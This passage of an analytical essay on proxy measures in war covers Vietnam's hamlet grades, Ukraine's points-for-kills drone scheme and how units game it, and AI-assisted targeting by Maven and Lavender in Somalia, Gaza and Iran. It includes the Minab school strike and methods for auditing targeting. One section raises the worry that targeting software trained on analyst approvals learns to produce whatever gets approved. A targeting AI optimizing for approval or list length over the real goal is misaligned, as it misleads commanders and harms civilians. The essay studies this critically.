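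Kocher and colleagues' method is weaker, though, because commanders may have bombed places they were already losing. They adjusted for who controlled the surrounding district and still found the effect. In another test, they used insurgent strength in July and August to predict bombing in September. Dell and Querubin object that earlier insurgent strength also affects later strength directly, so this test cannot isolate the effect of bombing. The two studies agree, but both depend on data from the Hamlet Evaluation System, and only Dell and Querubin's convincingly separates cause from effect.

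A better formula might have done less harm. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023) looked for changes to the system's tables that would have improved security, the economy and civic life while limiting the risk of making some places worse off. Under their revised tables, most places score as more secure, and economic and social conditions count for more and military ones for less. They conclude that the original system was too pessimistic.

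That conclusion has two problems. Jia and colleagues treat the grades from late 1969 as a guide to bombing in that quarter, but Dell and Querubin found that planners did not yet have them. The revised grades would also differ in meaning from the old ones. Under a formula chosen for its results, a hamlet may be graded secure because that grade would keep bombers away, even if insurgents are active there. This could save the hamlet, but it would mislead an officer who used the same grade to decide where to post troops. Leaving the grades alone and bombing less would have been a simpler reform.

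### How Ukraine's points work

The Hamlet Evaluation System influenced where force was used, but pilots received no reward for hitting a low-graded hamlet. Ukraine's scheme, officially named Army of Drones Bonus but usually called ePoints, rewards strikes directly. It began as a trial in August 2024.

A unit films a hit and uploads the footage to Delta, the military's battlefield information system. According to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, each claim normally needs at least two videos, typically one from the attack drone as it approaches and one from a surveillance drone that shows the result. Analysts in Kyiv check thousands of hits a day and decide whether each target was damaged or destroyed. The unit then spends its points on drones, ground robots, electronic warfare equipment and other supplies in an online shop, Brave1 Market.

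The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that a destroyed tank earns 40 points and a damaged one 20. A multiple rocket launcher earns up to 50. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing him, because Ukraine can use prisoners in exchanges. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* also mentions points for tasks that involve no attack, such as using an unmanned vehicle for a supply run that soldiers would otherwise have made.

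By spring 2026 about 95% of Ukraine's drone units used the scheme. *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports orders of about 14 billion hryvnia so far that year. In August the Defence Ministry said that units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year. Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that more than 400 units had received around 500,000 drones and other systems. These deliveries supplement the ordinary supply system.

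### Changing the price of a target

At first, killing an infantryman earned 2 or 3 points, far fewer than destroying a vehicle. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, reports that some crews chased armoured personnel carriers while Russian infantry came dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. After heated discussions between senior drone commanders and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, officials raised the points for killing infantry.

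| Date | Change | Infantrymen worth as much as one destroyed tank |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Pilot begins, with an infantryman worth 2 or 3 points | 20 or 13 |
| By mid-2025 | An infantryman is worth 6 points | 7 |
| September 2025 | Ministry doubles the points for infantry, to 12 | 3 |
| March 2026 | Extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems | 3 |
| April 2026 | A drone operator is worth twice as much as an infantryman | 3 |
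| 4 December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone is worth five times as much as a propeller-driven one | No new infantry value reported |

The BBC gives the original value of an infantryman as 2 points, while Shevko gives it as 3. Shevko was already reporting a value of up to 12 in June 2025, but Laichter dates the Defence Ministry's doubling to September. The full list of values is classified, which probably explains some of the confusion. The ministry's dates are the safest guide to when a change became official.

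Suppose a crew has a 10% chance of destroying a tank with one drone and a 50% chance of killing an infantryman. Attacking a tank worth 40 points earns an average of 4 points per drone. Attacking the infantryman earns an average of 1.5 points if he is worth 3, 3 points if he is worth 6, and 6 points if he is worth 12. A crew that cared only about points would therefore keep attacking tanks until the value of an infantryman rose to 12.

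Even a better-chosen point value is a crude guide, because points in the published examples depend on the kind of target and what happened to it, not on where it was. An infantryman about to enter a Ukrainian trench would therefore earn the crew as much as one waiting several kilometres behind the front, and no fixed value for infantry could be right for both.

The drone operators' rate shows that large errors can last for months. In June 2025 Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, complained that killing a skilled drone operator earned 3.2 points while killing an infantryman earned 12, though he considered operators far more dangerous to Ukrainian troops. The ministry announced the double rate for operators ten months later. If Karpiuk's figures were right, the value of an operator relative to an infantryman had risen more than sevenfold.

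The latest change applies to short-range air defence units that shoot down Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. It should lead units to put more effort into stopping these drones, but it could also lead some to save their interceptors for jets and let slower drones through, much as early crews went after vehicles and neglected infantry. The change is too recent to know whether it has had either effect.

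### What crews do for points

The scheme rewards hits that a unit can film, which are not always the most useful ones. Denys N., a drone pilot interviewed by Shevko, said his crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles, but often lacked one of the two recordings it needed. The attack drone's camera may fail just before impact, or the surveillance drone may be busy directing artillery. A pilot from another unit said the unit flew missions 10 to 15 km behind Russian lines that earned no points because it could not confirm the results. If units respond by flying fewer such missions, Russia's rear areas become safer, but the points total would not reflect this.

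Points also cause disputes over who made a hit, especially when artillery and several drones attack the same target. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also said that some deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. A second hit is sometimes useful because Russian troops might recover and repair a damaged vehicle, but if the vehicle is beyond repair, the extra drone only raises the score.

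Some units have withheld intelligence from neighbouring units, presumably because whoever makes the hit gets the points. Others have left quiet sectors exposed by moving drones to busier ones, where they can score more. A critic quoted by Shevko worries that a sector with few kills this month may get too little equipment to stop an attack next month.

Success also brings more equipment, which makes further success easier. Denys compares the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club without good players can't catch up. In one month, units earned a total of 914,101 points. A special operations centre of Ukraine's security service earned 101,074 of these and the drone brigade known as Madyar's Birds earned 66,718, together about 18% of the total.

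If skilled units use drones better, giving them more drones should do more damage to the Russian army, as the scheme's designers intend. But a high score can reflect a unit's size, equipment or position on the front as well as its skill. A new unit that would use extra drones well may never earn enough points to show it. The ordinary supply system limits this problem, since many units get only about 20% of their drones through the scheme. Deliveries can also be late. One captain said in June 2025 that her company had been waiting since January for drones it had earned.

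### The case for the scheme

Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, told Shevko that he blamed a minority of selfish commanders, not the points. As an example of good conduct, he described how his regiment and another unit destroyed three vehicles together and disagreed over one of them because each commander insisted that the other take the credit. One said that the other unit needed the drones more.

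Fedorenko is right that commanders can resist the incentive, but his example also shows that a unit that does so gives up equipment it needs. A badly designed reward can therefore be to blame as well as bad commanders. A well-designed scheme would require such sacrifices less often, for instance by splitting the points for a joint hit.

The frequent revisions are a better defence. Ukrainian officials have changed the values when Russia changed its tactics or when commanders complained, whereas a fixed list would have become steadily less useful. When Russia pulled its vehicles back and sent small groups on foot or on motorcycles, for example, Ukraine increased the reward for infantry. But officials can correct only the problems they notice. Crews chasing the wrong vehicles are fairly easy to see, while a deep mission that nobody flew or a warning that nobody passed on may leave no record.

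The scheme also produces a lot of data. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created it and is now defence minister, told the BBC that changing the values let his team see how motivation changed. According to Petrov, officials also study the highest-scoring units to find good methods and the lowest-scoring to see where they need help. Some units value the scheme simply because it replaces lost drones faster than ordinary supply.

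The same data are harder to interpret because people are rewarded for producing them. If recorded infantry casualties rise after the reward doubles, crews may be killing more infantry, or they may be filming and reporting more of the hits they already made. Video checks make it hard to invent hits, but they can't detect hits that nobody filmed. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine also uses the records to train artificial intelligence models. Software that proposes targets could inherit the records' bias toward hits that are easy to film.

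### When attrition is close to the goal

Ukraine has better reason to count dead soldiers than the United States had in Vietnam. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of about 50,000 Russian losses a month, more than Russia could replace. This is the same calculation as the crossover point. Ukrainian officials reported that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April, about 70% of the goal. Fedorov said that by then Russia had, for five months in a row, lost more soldiers than it could mobilize.

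The kill count tracks the strategic goal more closely in Ukraine than it did in South Vietnam because Russia is attacking with a conventional army. Its soldiers are easier to tell from civilians than Viet Cong guerrillas were, and analysts check the kills on video. Russia also recruits its soldiers far from where they die. Killing one near a Ukrainian village is unlikely to make the villagers join the Russian army, whereas American bombing apparently did push South Vietnamese villagers towards the Viet Cong. An army that can't replace its losses has fewer men for its next assault, but a militant group that needs only a few people to carry out a bombing can remain dangerous after losing most of its members.

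The casualty figures are uncertain. They combine the dead with the wounded, and some of the wounded may return to the front. Analysts also disagree about how much the losses limit Russia. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Washington Post that Russia couldn't build up reserves at this rate and might struggle to sustain its pace of operations. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security agreed that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited, but said it would not run out of manpower and that its forces were not shrinking significantly.

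It is also hard to tell how much the points contributed to these losses. Russia was sending large numbers of soldiers into assaults with heavy casualties, and Ukraine was getting better at using drones anyway. Nearly all drone units take part, so there is no large group of similar units without points to compare them with. In South Vietnam, the rounding of the grades happened to provide such a comparison.

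Kofman also thinks killing infantry won't be enough to win the war. He says Ukraine needs to regain its advantage in drones, coordinate its drone brigades better with the rest of the army and strike farther behind the front. The higher reward for killing drone operators helps with the first. The other two are harder to reward with points, because a unit that passes a target to a neighbouring unit may lose the points, and a unit that strikes far behind the front may have no second drone to film the result.

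## AI-assisted target selection in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Dell and Querubin could test the effect of the hamlet grades in South Vietnam because they recovered the formula that produced them. Outsiders have not seen the equivalent for the software that the US and Israeli militaries now use to find and rank targets. Outsiders do know roughly how many targets these militaries hit, some of the harm that followed and how the wars went. Strikes multiplied in Somalia, Gaza and Iran after the militaries began using the software, but officials had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia and Gaza. In Iran, the United States hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days without ending the war.

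### From sensor to damage report

A decision support system is software that combines intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the programme's two main innovations were a single display that combined data from drones, radar, satellites and text, and algorithms, trained on huge amounts of drone video, that could pick out people and vehicles. Google, the first big technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir replaced it. By the 2026 war with Iran, Maven also ran Anthropic's language model Claude, which The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls an additional reasoning layer.

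Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, divides the process into six stages in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. The last column of the table below gives examples of what software could score at each stage.

| Stage | What the software can do | What it can score |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect images, calls, messages and posts | Quality of a signal |
| Surveillance | Flag unusual activity at a site | Distance from the normal pattern |
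| Identification | Link a phone to a person and a person to a group | Likelihood of membership |
| Selection | Rank the candidates for a commander | Priority, civilians likely to be nearby |
| Strike | Track the target for the weapon | Confidence that it is the same object |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Physical damage |

People normally approve a selected target before the strike. How well they can check it depends on how much time they have and whether they can see evidence beyond what the software selected for them.

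In Airwars' fictional example, an army gives every resident a risk score from 1 to 10 and classes anyone who scores 7 or more as an enemy fighter. A man scores 7 because of his online contacts, six phone calls and three trips past a base. The analyst has three minutes to review the file, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. Airwars criticises these systems and chose details that show them failing, but the example still shows that somebody has to choose the cut-off.

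Suppose software ranks 10,000 people by how likely they are to be fighters. Of the first 5,000, 95% are fighters, and of the next 5,000, 75% are. An army that strikes only people in the first half of the list will be wrong 5% of the time. If it lowers the cut-off to include everyone, its overall error rate rises to 15%, which a commander might still accept, but 25% of the people it added are not fighters. An officer who has to produce more targets can always find them by lowering the cut-off, and the overall error rate will understate how often those added targets are wrong.

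None of the scores in the table measures how much violence a person's death would prevent, or whether it would bring a settlement closer.

### What outsiders do not know about the scores

Militaries have not published what their systems are trained to maximize, how the systems weigh different kinds of evidence, or what cut-offs they use. Outsiders also don't know whether analysts' approvals go back into training, which could teach a model to produce whatever analysts are likely to approve. The US military may not even have records of which strikes used AI. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says there is "no way of knowing" whether particular air strikes did.

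In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that militaries currently use these systems mainly for operational efficiency, which means generating as many potential high-value targets as possible. If commanders judge their staff by the length of the target list, the staff will optimize for length themselves, even with software that only ranks names. Proxy optimization therefore doesn't require a developer to train a system to maximize the number of targets, and Feldstein's description isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

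### Somalia after December 2017

Project Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that US special forces used. The journalist Katrina Manson revealed the date in her 2026 book on the programme, and Airwars used it to compare its records from before and after. The news site The Intercept published the results in November 2026 in Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds a calculation of deaths per strike.

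| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike. That part of the increase is less certain, because the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

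The main rival explanation is the change in US rules. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama's near-certainty rule there (The Intercept, 2020). Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. This happened nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" column includes some strikes under the looser rules. A cleaner test would compare only those nine months with the period after December 2017.

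The military's own counts suggest that the increase did not start with Maven. US Africa Command carried out 35 strikes in 2017, when Maven was in the country for at most a month, and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). In that article, officials gave a third explanation, that Somali forces had become more active and better at gathering information after raids, and so produced more targets.

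The early software also seems too inaccurate to have driven the increase. By Manson's account, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Unreliable software could still have caused mistakes, but people made plenty without it. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes a military review of a 2018 strike near El Buur that killed a young woman and her four-year-old daughter. The review found that analysts had felt pressure to strike quickly and had disagreed about who was in the vehicle, problems that don't depend on AI.

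Shabibi concludes that nothing in the record supports the claim that Maven reduced harm, though he doesn't claim that it caused the deaths. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep civilian deaths at 25. More accurate software can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if it also makes strikes easier to carry out.

The Intercept reported in 2020 that, according to experts, the looser standards might also lead the military to count more of the dead civilians as combatants. The change could therefore raise the number of civilians killed while lowering the number recorded, which would make official counts a poor way to detect the harm. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command has not released casualty estimates or assessments of civilian harm since 2025. It still publishes the number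 of strikes, which is only a measure of performance.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham made Israel's systems widely known by interviewing intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and in April 2024 he described Lavender, which rates people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had already praised the increase in the number of targets produced. He said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021.

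Six officers told Abraham that Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct, after which the army allowed much wider use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

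At twenty seconds per name, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. In twenty seconds, an officer could notice a woman's name or voice in the file but could not find out whether a man was a fighter or had merely been given a fighter's old phone.

The officers also described pressure to produce more targets. One recalled superiors shouting for more, and said that on days when there were too few, the army attacked people with lower scores. If he was right, the army lowered the score at which someone counted as a militant to meet demand for targets, and the average accuracy found in the first sample no longer applied.

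The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, the army also says these systems make its strikes more precise.

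Both accounts describe a system that combines intelligence on suspected militants and leaves the decision to a person. They disagree mainly about whether that person made a real check. The claim that there was no real check relies on a handful of anonymous officers, but their accounts were detailed and agreed with each other. The army has not published records that would show how long its reviews took or how often analysts rejected a name.

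Later reporting focused more on the orders than on the software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the first day of the war, the army had authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October but said it followed the law. Abraham's sources had also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander.

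The number of bystander deaths an army allows per strike can affect the civilian death toll far more than errors in identification. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, hits the wrong man in ten of them and kills five bystanders every time. It would kill 510 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 people. If the army kept making the same mistakes but killed only one bystander per strike, it would save 400. These numbers are invented, but they show how a debate limited to Lavender's accuracy can leave out most of the harm.

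In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up roughly 17% of the total. The military disputed the figures. The database would omit fighters the military could not name, and the death toll covers every kind of attack, so the percentage can't be used to judge AI-assisted strikes. Still, after nineteen months of collecting targets faster than ever, the army had by its own records killed a minority of the fighters it knew about. Abraham, quoted by the Arab Reform Initiative, says AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of an attack based on data.

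### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Institute cites a US Central Command count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 320 a day after the first day. According to Foreign Policy in Focus, Maven supported almost all of the US strikes.

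The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son replaced him, and Iran kept fighting. Jordan studied only armed groups, but states also have the succession rules and large organizations that she associates with resilience.

Soon after the attack began, Trump announced several objectives, ranging from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region.

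The war went on. A preliminary peace deal was in place by mid-June, although Price (2026), in *As officials again say Iran war could soon end*, found that some of Trump's objectives were unfulfilled. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, judged that he had achieved none of them. AP's *Airstrikes have paused and talks are pressing forward* (2026) reported that the United States bombed Iran for nearly two more weeks in July, then paused for talks. At the end of August, AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported no clear way out, although Trump had repeatedly said that the war was won or a deal was nearly complete. By early September, the two sides were attacking each other again. In late November, O'Connor found that Iran was still striking US forces in the region and some of the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait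 of Hormuz.

Cooper's claim is compatible with this outcome. Iran may have lost most of its missiles and still had enough to frighten tanker crews, since a few hits a month can close a shipping lane. If so, destroying much of Iran's weaponry would have achieved very little of what the United States wanted in the strait.

The July campaign is the clearest example, because the planners nearly finished their list. O'Connor writes that Cooper told Washington the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which draws on the same Axios report, applies the remark only to the two weeks of strikes meant to protect shipping. Cooper said those strikes had reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. Shortages of interceptor missiles and diplomacy led by Oman also influenced the decision to pause. So the United States had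 hit most of the targets it had listed for protecting shipping, though other targets remained in Iran, and Iran could still threaten ships four months later.

Feldstein argues that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised when the war did not go as they expected. The declarations of victory are consistent with his argument but don't prove it, because a president may announce a victory he doesn't believe in. Feldstein has a stronger case when he says that these systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success.

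The war's aims also changed, from missiles and nuclear weapons at the start to shipping by July. *Trump aides, fearing a midterm rout, push to keep Iran war 'quiet'* (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) reports that by September the president's top aides wanted to prevent an escalation before the November elections to limit Republican losses. A ranking of Iranian missile sites could have been excellent for the first aim, useful for the second and harmful for the third.

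### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 155 to more than 175, and most of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

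The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials involved in it spoke to Bloomberg, and Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarizes what they described:

- US databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
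- The planners used old satellite images. A commercial image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.
- Some staff relied too heavily on Maven. They expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they thought it would.

Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took minutes.

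The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm teams, whose job was to prevent such mistakes, by about 90% to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. At an hour per target and eight hours a day, one person would have needed 125 days to review the 1,000 targets, and the old team of ten would have needed more than twelve days. Even the larger team could only have checked that many targets if it had started well before the war or had software to find the doubtful ones.

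Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that looks for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. The feature has reportedly caught some anomalies, which suggests that software could have helped in Minab if somebody had asked for this check earlier. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

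Lawfare, a site on national security law, argues that the real problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not it included AI. Earlier mistakes support this. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites the 2015 US attack on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 people and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The closest parallel is from 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at its former address. Records can go out of date with or without AI, but a faster process leaves less time to question them.

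The official inquiry began in March, and more than 120 House Democrats asked that month what part AI had played. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported further demands in July. The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the main report had been almost complete for months, but it was still unpublished on 26 November. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Trump first blamed Iran and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

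### The case for the systems

Commanders value these systems mainly for speed. Cooper said in March that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and helped leaders "cut through the noise". The benefit is clearest in tasks that don't involve choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery half an hour late may already be dead, so faster warnings directly serve the goal of keeping pilots alive.

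Software can also search more widely than people can. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi recounts that Maven detected an approaching vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The commander needed to know who was inside, which detecting the vehicle did not establish. A survivor later said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press when the attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

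Supporters also expect fewer mistakes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes hopes that AI will reduce civilian deaths and doubts that it can replace professional judgement. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organization CNA, argues that governments have concentrated on making AI weapons safe and neglected ways to use AI to protect civilians. A system that searches every database could flag that a supposed barracks has a school website. This argument is plausible, and the feature Palantir added after Minab is some evidence for it, but no public data show that AI has prevented such mistakes on a large scale.

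A lower error rate could still lead to more mistakes if the number of targets rises. If planners choose 100 targets a day and get 1% wrong, they make one mistake a day. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day, they make five.

### Could we, and should we

Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the military could strike a target under international law, and the policy adviser answers "should we?" No fixed rule settles the second question. A lawful strike may anger a third party whose support is necessary for a settlement, divide an alliance or lose the attacker the help of local people.

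Existing software mostly helps with the measurable parts of a strike, such as estimating who is in a building and how far the blast will reach. To judge whether a strike is wise, an adviser needs a view of what the war is for and what the enemy will do next. In Khamenei's case, that meant predicting who would succeed him and whether the successor would be more willing to make peace. The killing of Hakimullah Mehsud in 2013, just as he was reportedly ready for talks, raised the same question on a smaller scale.

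A language model inside a targeting system could write an answer to the "should we" question, but it would be hard to know whether the answer was any good. Researchers have studied the drone campaign in Pakistan for more than a decade and still don't know whether it raised or lowered the number of attacks there. Developers would have no reliable set of correct answers for training or testing a model on the political effects of strikes.

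No policy adviser could consider 1,000 targets separately in a day. Advisers would have to judge whole classes of target in advance, such as power stations or political leaders, and accept that some individual cases will be wrong. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. His proposal does not depend on people being wise, since the planners in South Vietnam had plenty of time to ask whether they should bomb a hamlet and often bombed it anyway.

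### How much to blame on the software

One way to divide the responsibility is to imagine each case without the software. In Iran, the main failure would probably have remained. O'Connor notes that the United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still struggled to define or reach victory. American officials complained of running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. In Somalia, the looser rules and more active local forces would still have led to more strikes. In Gaza, officers would still have had permission to kill up to 20 civilians for one ordinary fighter.

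Without AI-assisted target selection, there might have been fewer strikes. An army with permission to attack every junior militant must still identify and locate them, and the rules in Gaza mattered as much as they did because analysts could supply enough names. In Iran, the administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and software that reduced hours of work to minutes made that easier to achieve. Blaming only the policy would overlook the software's role, since officials tend to ask for more of whatever becomes easier to produce.

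The opposite test keeps the software and changes the policy. A connected database, current images and a properly staffed review team could have saved the children in Minab, even with Maven still in use. Stricter limits on civilian deaths would have prevented many deaths in Gaza, even with Lavender's reported error rate. Policy therefore looks like the larger cause of the gap between strikes and strategic goals in all three places. The software probably contributed most to the number of targets and to how little time people had to question them.

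Nobody can put a percentage on either share without knowing which strikes used the software and what it recommended. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In 2026, while the Minab inquiry was still open, the deputy defense secretary announced that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a status meant to secure its funding and expand its use across the military.

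## Detecting that a targeting measure has parted from its goal

An auditor with good records could find out within weeks that a targeting system often picks the wrong people, but it can take years to learn that killing the right people isn't reducing violence. By then, a system that proposes hundreds of targets a day will have proposed hundreds of thousands. Militaries have several ways to check, but most of them need records started before the strikes begin. The US offices that did part of this work lost most of their staff in 2025.

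| Method | What it needs | What it would show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome fixed in advance | A written goal, area and period, and independent record-keepers | Whether violence fell as much as planners expected | Small changes take years to detect |
| Tracking scores against outcomes | The score behind each strike, and later violence in the same area | Whether high scores and extra strikes still help | Other events in the war affect the later strikes |
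| Hits against misses, or cases on either side of a cut-off | A record of every attempt and every unrounded score | The effect of a strike on otherwise similar cases | Few cases, or officers who move the cut-off |
| Independent casualty records | Witnesses, local reporters and access | Deaths that the military missed or misclassified | Remote areas, and doubt about who was a fighter |
| Review of a random sample of files | Rejected as well as approved targets, and fresh evidence | Wrong identities, and whether human approval adds anything | No information on whether a correct strike reduced violence |
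| Pausing rule | A limit agreed before the campaign | When to stop and investigate | False alarms, and leaders who ignore it |

### Choosing the outcome in advance

In *Dealing with uncertainty*, van Um and Pisoiu trace much of the disagreement about counterterrorism to researchers' choice of indicators. One supporter of US drone strikes cited about 3,300 dead militants as evidence of success, while critics cited civilian deaths, al-Qaeda's propaganda output or the damage to relations with Pakistan.

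A government that picks its measure after a campaign has the same freedom. If officials look at ten unrelated measures of violence and nothing has really changed, there is a 22% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement. To avoid choosing a measure this way, they have to write down the measure, the area, the period and the expected change before the first strike. The area should be larger than the one they plan to bomb, because attacks may move elsewhere. The period should be long enough for militants to adapt, because short-term studies tend to miss such adaptation, according to van Um and Pisoiu.

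People whose careers depend on the records should not keep them. Dell and Querubin used separate surveys by Vietnamese interviewers in South Vietnam to help check what the American advisers had reported.

### Thirty-two months before and thirty-two after

Suppose militants carry out an average of 20 attacks a month, and the number varies independently at random. Most months will then have between 11 and 29 attacks. A campaign of strikes reduces the average to 17. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none. The number of months needed on each side of the campaign's start is

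n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 + 17) / (20 − 17)² ≈ 32.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The sum 20 + 17 measures the random variation because the variance of a purely random count equals its average. The formula divides by the square of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples the wait.

| Attacks a month after strikes begin | Months needed before, and again after |
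|---|---|
| 19 | 306 |
| 17 | 32 |
| 15 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 to 3 |

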